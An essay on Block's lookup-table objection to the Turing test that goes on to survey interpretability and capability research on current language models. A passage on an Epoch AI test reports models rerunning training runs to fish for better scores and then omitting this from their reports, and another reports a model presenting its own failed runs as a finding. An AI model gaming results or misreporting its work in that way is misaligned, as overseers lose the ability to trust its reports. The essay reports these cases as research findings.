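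Some critics agree that the machine is unintelligent but deny that its processing shows this. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that its linguistic behaviour does. The machine's table contains nothing about events after it was written, but Block replies that the machine could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Ignorance of the news is not a lack of intelligence, so a critic would need to find a fault in what the machine says that shows it is unintelligent.

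Another objection is that a person could go on talking after the table had run out. Block answers that people have limits too, since few could keep up a test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. One could reply that a person's ability to use language would be unlimited if memory, boredom and death did not interfere. But this describes the mechanisms inside the person, which behaviourists hoped to avoid doing.

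### The size of the table

Suppose the speakers have a vocabulary of 20,000 words and exchange 300 words, which takes about a minute and a half of speech. Each word can be any of the 20,000, so there are 20,000³⁰⁰ possible strings. Since 20,000 is 2 × 10⁴, this equals 2³⁰⁰ × 10¹²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁹⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, but removing the nonsense still leaves too many. By Shannon's estimate, English carries about five bits per word, which makes the next word about as hard to guess as a choice among 32 equally likely ones. That leaves about 32³⁰⁰ conversations, or 10⁴⁵¹. In the tree version, only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities. If the interrogator types half of the 300 words, the machine needs about 32¹⁵⁰ replies, or 10²²⁶. Even if every atom could store 10¹⁸ replies, the table would fill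 about 10¹²⁸ universes. This is an underestimate, because the interrogator can also type nonsense, and the machine needs a sensible reply to that too.

Block mentions a rough figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour-long conversation. McDermott allows longer remarks and about fifty exchanges, and estimates about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branching points.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. He adds that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a human head.

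### Whether an impossible machine matters

Copeland agrees that the machine presumably does not think, but denies that this undermines Turing's test. He distinguishes claims that are true in the actual world from claims that are true in every possible world. A definition must hold in every possible world, so if "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, no possible world contains a married bachelor. In Copeland's view, Turing needed only the claim that whatever plays the imitation game well in the actual world thinks, because he was not defining thinking. A machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim.

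This is a good defence of the test as a way of finding out whether something thinks. But Block's imaginary machine is still relevant to what thinking is, even if no interrogator ever meets one.

Copeland sees in the BBC discussion of January 1952 a hint of how Turing might have replied. Newman said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester machine analyse every possible variation of a chess game and choose the best move, "if you didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years". He added that for a machine to solve a problem, it has to solve it within a reasonable time. Turing agreed that the time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

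*An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* cites this exchange as evidence that Turing knew a giant look-up table could do well in his game. That reads a lot into the exchange. Newman's routine works out variations as it needs them, which takes little storage but an enormous amount of time, whereas Block's machine has very little to work out but needs an enormous store. Turing could have objected to both on practical grounds, since both go through every possibility instead of selecting the promising ones. But he was talking about engineering, and he did not say whether Newman's routine would be thinking if it ever finished.

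### Detecting a table by talking to it

Shieber (2007) grants in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that a short conversation could expose any physically possible version of it.

A small table could happen to contain replies to every question the interrogator asks. Shieber addresses this by borrowing the interactive proof from computer science, in which one party asks unpredictable questions until the chance that the other is bluffing becomes negligible. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Its chance of replying sensibly in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations is at most about 1 in 500. For at least 750 of 1,000, the chance is at most about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does that well can almost certainly handle most of the conversations nobody tried. If it works by look-up, its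 table must contain the replies to those conversations too.

Shieber then asks how large a table the universe could hold. Even if each smallest meaningful volume of space stored one bit, he puts the limit below 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table would exceed that limit after about 670 bits. At five bits per word, a conversation reaches this point in some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe's capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger than estimated, about 800 words would exceed it. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter could store the table, because current physics limits the information in a region however finely its matter divides.

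A table that filled the universe would also be useless, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014) calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* that the longest test a memorising machine could pass is about 37 seconds if we ignore this delay, and about 27 if we allow for it. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

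So a machine that talks sensibly for an hour, on any subject the interrogator likes, is not using a complete table. Shieber claims only that Block's example gives no reason to doubt that such a machine is thinking, not that it must be. Block would add that anyone who requires a thinker to manage without an enormous store of answers has already put a condition on its internal processing. Both can be right, because whether something thinks may depend on its internal processing, and its conversation may still be good evidence of that processing.

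Block also suggested that a much smaller machine might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. It would combine some small tables with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that make the table significantly smaller and still let the machine pass. In his example, an interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine for his name. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name. A program that stores the name and inserts it when needed requires only one copy, but it has started to keep track of whom it is talking to. With enough improvements of this kind, the program would no longer work by look-up, and Block's verdict on the table would not automatically apply to it.

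### A book for adding numbers

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, makes a similar point with arithmetic. His paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces Searle's Chinese room with a room where the task is much easier to analyse. In 3:AM Magazine's retelling, a person uses a book to add twenty ten-digit numbers. The numbers contain 200 digits in total, so a book that listed the answer to every such problem would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries.

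A usable book is very short, with only a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and instructions for working from right to left and carrying. Someone who memorises that book has learned to add. Levesque uses the example against Searle, who had said he could memorise his rule book and still not understand Chinese. If the only books small enough to memorise contain a real method, perhaps nobody could memorise one without acquiring the ability it describes.

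The example works well for the ability to add, but less well for understanding. If the book used unfamiliar symbols in place of digits, someone could follow it perfectly without realising that the symbols stood for numbers, like the clerk who multiplied columns of figures without knowing that they described horses. Searle could say the same about Chinese, since much of what he says he lacks is knowledge of what the words stand for. Levesque does show that an imaginary book that lists every answer can mislead us about what a realistic book would have to contain.

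### The people who wrote the table

A common reply to Block is that whoever wrote the table did think. Block agrees, and says that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also transmits somebody else's sensible replies. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, while the programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything.

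In *PHIL/AI*, a post to an internet mailing list, Finney (1997) concluded that the table is no threat to Turing's test. On this view, whoever talks to the table is really talking to the person or program that created it, and that is where the mind is. So the interrogator correctly detects thinking but is wrong about where and when it happened.

This claim resembles Hartree's remark that the designers of a computer do all its thinking beforehand, but it is narrower. Block denies that every machine merely displays its designers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as a child's solutions belong to her and not to her parents. The lookup table, however, can only give replies that its programmers wrote.

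The table would be unintelligent even if no one had written it. Block imagines an identical table that came into existence by a cosmic accident. No one thought of its puns, so we can't credit them to a programmer, but the machine still only matches and copies strings.

McDermott proposes a different origin for the table. He supposes that a program thinks as Aunt Bertha does. Programmers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repeated steps one after another. McDermott shows that, for a conversation of limited length, repeating such changes could in principle reduce the program to a table of possible inputs and replies. Every change preserves the program's answers, and the program doesn't obviously stop thinking at any step. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too.

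This is the most serious challenge to the claim that the table machine does not think, but it assumes that a change which preserves the answers also preserves the thinking, which Block denies. If I work out every product up to 99 × 99 and print them in a book, someone who looks up 13 × 17 gets the same answer I did but is not multiplying. I did the multiplying when I made the book. Similarly, McDermott's transformations do the original program's work in advance for every possible conversation. The lack of a sharp point at which thinking stops proves little, since there is also no sharp point at which a man losing his hair becomes bald.

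### The process definition

Block's conclusion leads to a process definition, under which thinking is the right kind of internal processing, whether or not it is conscious. Two systems could then give the same responses in every actual and possible conversation, even if only one of them is thinking.

Mays could accept Block's example and explain it by saying that the table machine makes no conscious judgments, but we can see what is wrong with the machine without asking whether it is conscious. Block imagines an unintelligent man with a photographic memory who conducts a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that philosophers have prepared. He is conscious throughout, but the brilliance belongs to the philosophers because he had no part in working out the arguments. A process definition directly explains why the brilliance isn't his. It also allows that Poincaré was thinking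 before he stepped onto the omnibus, if the processing that produced his idea was of the right kind.

Block says little about which kind of processing is right. The table machine lacks "richness" of processing, and he suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. He defends his brevity by pointing out that one can reject a definition of "life" that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition. That defense is fair if the aim is only to refute the repaired definition, but anyone applying a process definition to a new machine needs to know more.

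### Which processes qualify

Several writers require a thinking machine to produce its answers economically, which excludes the table. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to keep the number of possibilities to be searched from exploding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding such a condition to the behaviourist definition, and McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek want a machine to compress its information about the world. Block objects that avoiding the explosion could mean preventing it altogether or only postponing it. Human beings may fail the first test, since our methods may work only because our problems are small, and a table might pass the second if the conversation is short enough.

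Requiring economy may also count too many machines as thinking. Block imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. It needs no list of conversations, because the same equations work for an hour or a decade. He thought it was arguably just calculating particle movements, not thinking. He was equally doubtful about a machine that simulates your psychological mechanisms, though Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this second doubt went too far. Many people would say that the psychological simulation does think, because it has counterparts to the steps that lead you to your answers.

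A more specific proposal is that a thinker generates new answers from compact general rules. This explains why Levesque's short book is better than the impossible one, and why we credit a pupil who can multiply numbers she has never seen. But a pocket calculator also gets new sums right from compact rules. One can accept that it thinks a little, as Berkeley would have, or require rules that apply to many subjects and that the system can revise when they fail. The second choice is closer to what people usually mean, but it leaves open how many subjects and how much revision are enough.

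The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson look instead at how a system's states affect one another. As McDermott quotes them, the table's earlier states play "the wrong kind of role" in causing its later ones. When a person learns that you are a vegetarian, that one belief affects what she cooks, which restaurant she suggests and what she tells her husband. In the table, each of these consequences is a separate entry, and only the care of the table's author connects them. This seems to be a real defect, but it is harder to say which connections every thinker must have.

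People who answer that question usually start with humans, the only thinkers they know well, so their list is likely to favour creatures like us. Block considers the complaint that if our word "intelligence" does not apply to a very different system, its word "shmintelligence" does not apply to us, and neither word is obviously better. He replies that he excludes the table because of what it lacks, not merely because it differs from us. He would count Martians as intelligent if they traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, even if psychologists found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

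That reply clears Block of the charge, but only because he rules out one kind of processing and does not say what all thinkers share. Anyone who lists what they share has to choose how general to make the list. A list based closely on human memory and reasoning would exclude the Martians, while one general enough to include them might also include the calculator. We are sure about very few cases besides human beings and the lookup table, so we have little to test a list against.

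Human beings also look some things up. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and uses this to work out 70 × 80 has recalled one answer and derived another. Recalling the first does not make her less of a thinker. We could apply a process definition to each answer separately, or ask how many of its answers a system has to work out. Block's table does not help us choose between these approaches, because it works out none of its answers.

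## How current language models reach correct answers

A language model recalls some things and works out others. Researchers can now see this in some cases by reading the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and changing some of them to find out whether the answer changes.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. It passes text through many layers of simple units called neurons that each produce a number. Most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to learn much from any single one. So they trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using 30 million "features", which more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They traced which features strengthened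 which others while the model answered a prompt. Because the second network is an imperfect copy, they checked their findings by suppressing or strengthening the same features in Claude itself.

Given 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for their last digits, 6 and 9, led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The researchers call part of the last-digit path a look-up table, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

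When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights. Maier's subjects gave wrong accounts of their own thinking in much the same way.

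Nobody at Anthropic designed the two paths, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active in text that contained no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it became active at volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for this volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

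The clerk who multiplied columns of racing figures could only apply his formula to the columns someone sent him. Claude had to work out from a page of references that it had to add to get the next number, and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it works this out.

### Arithmetic from many clues

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied whether four language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column addition that children learn, or by remembering answers from their training text. They concluded that the models did neither.

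The researchers worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B and used only arithmetic problems that it got right. In one example, they gave it "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with what that component had produced for "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much less likely the model became to answer 158 and how much more likely to answer 38. A large change meant that the component mattered to the calculation. When they set all the other components to their average values, the ones that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, the model needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them.

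Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern and make certain answers slightly more likely. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. If a second neuron made answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for answers between 140 and 165, only 158 would fit all three patterns. Real neurons don't rule out other answers, so the model gets the right answer when enough of them make it more likely.

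Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and classed 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics. Their standard was fairly lenient, since a neuron qualified if the sums that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums that fitted a heuristic's pattern. They also found that the heuristics appeared early in training and already explained most of the model's correct answers at that point, so the model had not started with a different method and later dropped it.

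The bag of heuristics lies between Levesque's impossibly long list of sums and his short book of rules. Each heuristic helps with many sums and none contains the answer to a particular one, so the model isn't a look-up table. But the heuristics don't amount to a rule that works for numbers of any length either. Someone who requires a thinker to use compact general rules would say that Llama does not think when it subtracts. That standard may be too strict, because people also estimate a total and check its last digit, and we still call that thinking.

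Claude 3.5 Haiku and the four models in the arithmetic study all date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered without writing out any steps. A newer model that writes out a long calculation may well reach its answer differently.

### Different networks for the same sum

Networks don't all learn the same method, even for very simple problems. One example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers had found that a small network trained on such sums turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) later reported that other networks use a quite different method.

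That method starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. The numbers 8 and 6, which add up to 2 on the dial, have their halfway point in the direction of 7. The numbers 12 and 2 also add up to 2, but their halfway point is in the direction of 1, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line from 1 to 7, and each other total has its own line, so the line identifies the total. The lines cut the dial into slices like a pizza's, which gives the method its name. The method fails for 4 and 10, whose halfway point is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the method side by side, presumably so that one copy can make up for the gaps in another. Which method a network learns depends on details of its construction, and a small change can switch it from one to the other.

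*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how deep this difference goes. It argues that both kinds of network do something like an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In a pizza network with a dial of 59 numbers, one group of neurons responds strongly at roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and the network's answer is the number where the groups' strong responses coincide.

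Both descriptions can be right, because the two networks are strongly equivalent, in Pylyshyn's sense, only if we leave out enough detail. Anyone who defines thinking by its process therefore has to decide how much detail matters.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) is about networks that produce the same output but are organised very differently inside. It proposes that the usual kind of training tends to leave a network "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured network, what ought to be one piece of knowledge is stored in several disconnected places. A child who had learned 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 as unrelated facts might get one right and the other wrong. In an entangled network, things that should be independent interfere with each other, as if correcting the child's spelling of "seven" made him worse at his seven times table.

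If this is true of large models, it counts against them on one of the better process definitions. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected that Block's table stored each consequence of a fact as a separate entry. A badly fractured network would have the same fault to a lesser degree. But the proposal is a hypothesis, and there is evidence against the extreme version. Claude used the same feature to add a 6 and a 9 in sums, astronomical tables and journal volumes.

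### Recalling an answer or working it out

A language model may give a correct answer by recalling its training text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Claude completed it with "Austin". Claude could have memorised the last word of a similar sentence in its training text, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

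The researchers found that some features led straight from Dallas to Austin, and others went through Texas. To check whether the Texas step mattered, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which showed that it was using its representation of the state to choose the capital.

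The researchers used the same kind of test on a medical question. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked what other symptom to check for, the model suggested disturbed vision, which is a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble, the other diagnosis it had active features for.

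The model can also prepare part of an answer in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

In another medical example, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared the possible diagnoses. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their examples from the successes, so the examples show that a language model sometimes works out an answer in steps, but not how often it does so.

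### Working that does not match the problem

Many models now write pages of working before they answer, which would be useful if it showed how they reached the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports an experiment on whether the content of such working matters. The researchers trained networks from scratch on problems that a conventional program can solve, so that they could check every step as well as the solution. Some networks learned from problems and solutions alone. Others also saw correct working, and a third group saw working that belonged to a different problem.

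Networks trained on correct working did much better than those trained only on solutions, but they sometimes reached a correct solution after invalid steps. Networks trained on irrelevant working did about as well as those trained on correct working, and did better on problems unlike the ones in their training. So the benefit of writing out steps did not depend on the steps making sense to a reader. Perhaps the extra text helps simply by letting a network do more computation before it answers.

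In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling a model's intermediate tokens "thinking". They think the name leads people to treat these tokens as evidence of how the model works, and therefore to misuse models and do questionable research.

They are right that the name proves nothing, but their experiment used networks trained from scratch on a narrow kind of problem. Commercial models learn from an enormous amount of text in which the steps usually bear on the answer, so they may have learned to use such steps. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from writing steps without using their content. To find out whether a particular model uses the content of its steps, we have to alter them and see whether the answer changes.

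### An attempt to rediscover a method

A model's working can also contain things that its final report leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent something or only repeat what it has read. The researchers picked a recent technique for training language models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had not seen the technique to devise something as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

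Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching the improvement that the human researchers had made. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training slower. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains outside the task, and even this seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable's method produced no improvement.

Both models then repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their working shows that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. In this case the working described what had happened more accurately than the reports did, which is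 some evidence against dismissing all such text as empty.

Before the researchers had finished, the two companies released newer models whose training text probably described the human technique. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Its report didn't name the technique, but the model had searched the project's files for the technique's abbreviation. The other, Fable 5.1, tried to rebuild the technique too but gave up after several poor results. Both models still did worse than the people who invented the technique, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the original paper.

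This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model is just a store of remembered answers. Block's machine only has to find the right entry. Astra had all or most of the right entry but still had to turn it into working code and choose experiments, which it did imperfectly.

### The Unique Games proof

Mathematics is the hardest case for Mays because AI systems have produced correct answers there that nobody had before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations of the form x − y = b, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is "NP-hard", which means at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows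 a fast method.

The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean certifies any valid proof, however it was found, even one typed by Mays's regiment of monkeys. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof, or almost any of the others. So for a time, the theorem had a certified proof, but no one could have explained why it was true.

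Aaronson and his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, are both theoretical computer scientists, and she had been trying to prove the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she texted him that the paper was "horribly written" and that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness". In this field, a code is a way of writing something down with so much repetition that a checker who reads only a few places will probably notice an error.

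She kept to her first impression of the proof after studying it for weeks with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other experts. In the lecture abstract that appears in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she described the innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". Like most human inventions, it builds on something familiar, in this case the standard Hadamard code. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with that code had got stuck, and the new code avoids the difficulty.

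None of the ways a bettor could be right without judging horses explains this proof. Lean accepts any valid step, but nearly all valid steps bring a proof no closer to its goal, so a system that picked them at random would keep proving trivialities. Large proofs also contain many steps. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models produced in November, runs to 17.4 million lines. Copying does not explain the proof either, since there was none to copy. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first. A table could not have contained the proof unless someone had already found it.

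On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications a computer needs to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for a square grid of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs show that the number of operations grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, but they give different lower limits. So the two systems cannot have used the same argument throughout.

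Mays could still say that the machine only produced marks, and that nobody had *judged* the Unique Games proof to be correct until Moshkovitz and her colleagues worked through it and supplied the understanding. But Turing's oral examination tests understanding, and Moshkovitz conducted a small one. She asked Astra what the central device in the proof was supposed to achieve, and Astra gave reasonable statements by combining claims from all over the paper. Astra may not be the system that found the proof, so the exchange is better evidence of whether a language model can follow such a proof than of how one discovered it.

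Mays can consistently insist that thought requires consciousness, but he then has to accept that a system can, without thinking, invent the idea that experts had lacked for years. He would have to say the same about the unconscious work Poincaré did before stepping onto the omnibus, although in Poincaré's case a conscious man did then recognise the idea as the one he wanted.

### Weaker results on ordinary research

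Outside mathematics, the evidence is much less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of the same tests. In one experiment it designed on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In general, the systems did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgment.

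One explanation for part of the difference between the systems' calculation and their judgment is that a mathematician or a machine can check a proof step by step and try again, while no program can determine whether a research question is interesting. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the systems cannot judge. Ryle held that an intelligent person applies criteria and doesn't merely satisfy them. In mathematics, Lean can apply many of the criteria for the system. Astra failed to detect its own mistake at Epoch, where it had to do the checking itself.

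The comparison also understates the models' abilities, because Epoch tested publicly available models and some of the proofs came from internal ones. But it overstates them in another way, because a company that publishes 372 successes doesn't reveal how many problems its system failed to solve. Aaronson noticed that a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis was missing from OpenAI's release and assumed the company had tried and failed to prove it. A few weeks later, a start-up proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model.

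However, poor research is not evidence that the researcher didn't think. A student who mistakes a fault in her equipment for a discovery has usually thought about it, but badly. The failures at Epoch count against a model only if thinking is defined to require good judgment across many subjects, a standard many people would also fail to meet.

### Who says that these systems think

People who disagree about whether language models think often agree about what the experiments found, but differ over what a system has to do, or be, to count as thinking.

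Some writers look mainly at results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that AI cannot perform, then name another once AI has performed it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who once said that a machine would think when it could solve a famous mathematical problem. It doesn't apply to Mays or Jefferson, who never said that results alone would satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever also start from the fact that a model answers questions. They don't define thinking by results, but their argument would let us infer that a model thinks from its answers, without examining how it works internally.

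Aaronson's joke about stochastic parrots refers to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Mays made a similar complaint about meaningless marks. The objection is that words must be connected to the world in the right way, and it doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness. The proofs are a weaker reply to it than they seem, because in pure mathematics a symbol's meaning lies largely in its relations to other symbols. A system could be superb at proofs without knowing what "Dallas" refers to.

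Lindsey and colleagues implicitly rely on a process definition of thought. They say that Claude performs "genuine two-step reasoning" about Dallas because an intermediate step helps produce the answer. They are more cautious about the medical case, where they put "thinking about" in quotation marks. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations under each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but find the evidence about the models' dispositions to act inconclusive. Grzankowski and Keeling's group accepts ascribing beliefs and desires to models in some circumstances, but advises much more caution about consciousness.

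Kambhampati and colleagues also judge by process when they deny that the steps a model writes out are thinking. Their denial covers only the written text, so a model could still reason internally, as Claude did about Texas, even if what it writes has little to do with that reasoning.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager disagree with Lindsey's group more directly, since they hold that a language model's thoughts, if it has any, follow one another by association. They could say that Dallas brings up Texas and Texas brings up Austin. But the features for Dallas and for "capital" contributed separately. The model named the capitals of other states when the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, and gave words that were not capitals when they suppressed those for naming a capital. An associationist can answer that two cues together often bring up what neither would alone, so the Dallas experiment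 can't decide between these descriptions. It would help to know whether the model can use the same step in an unfamiliar argument, where it couldn't reach the answer through an established association.

These experiments do not settle the question for people who share Mays's definition, because none of them tests for consciousness. A feature that represents pre-eclampsia is no more a sign of experience than a nerve cell that responds to a face. Millière and Buckner report that most specialists doubt that current language models are conscious. Anyone who accepts both that view and the epistemic definition must conclude that the models do not think, and that a system can produce the Unique Games proof without thinking. Someone with a process definition can agree about consciousness and about every experiment, and still say that the system that found the new code was thinking.
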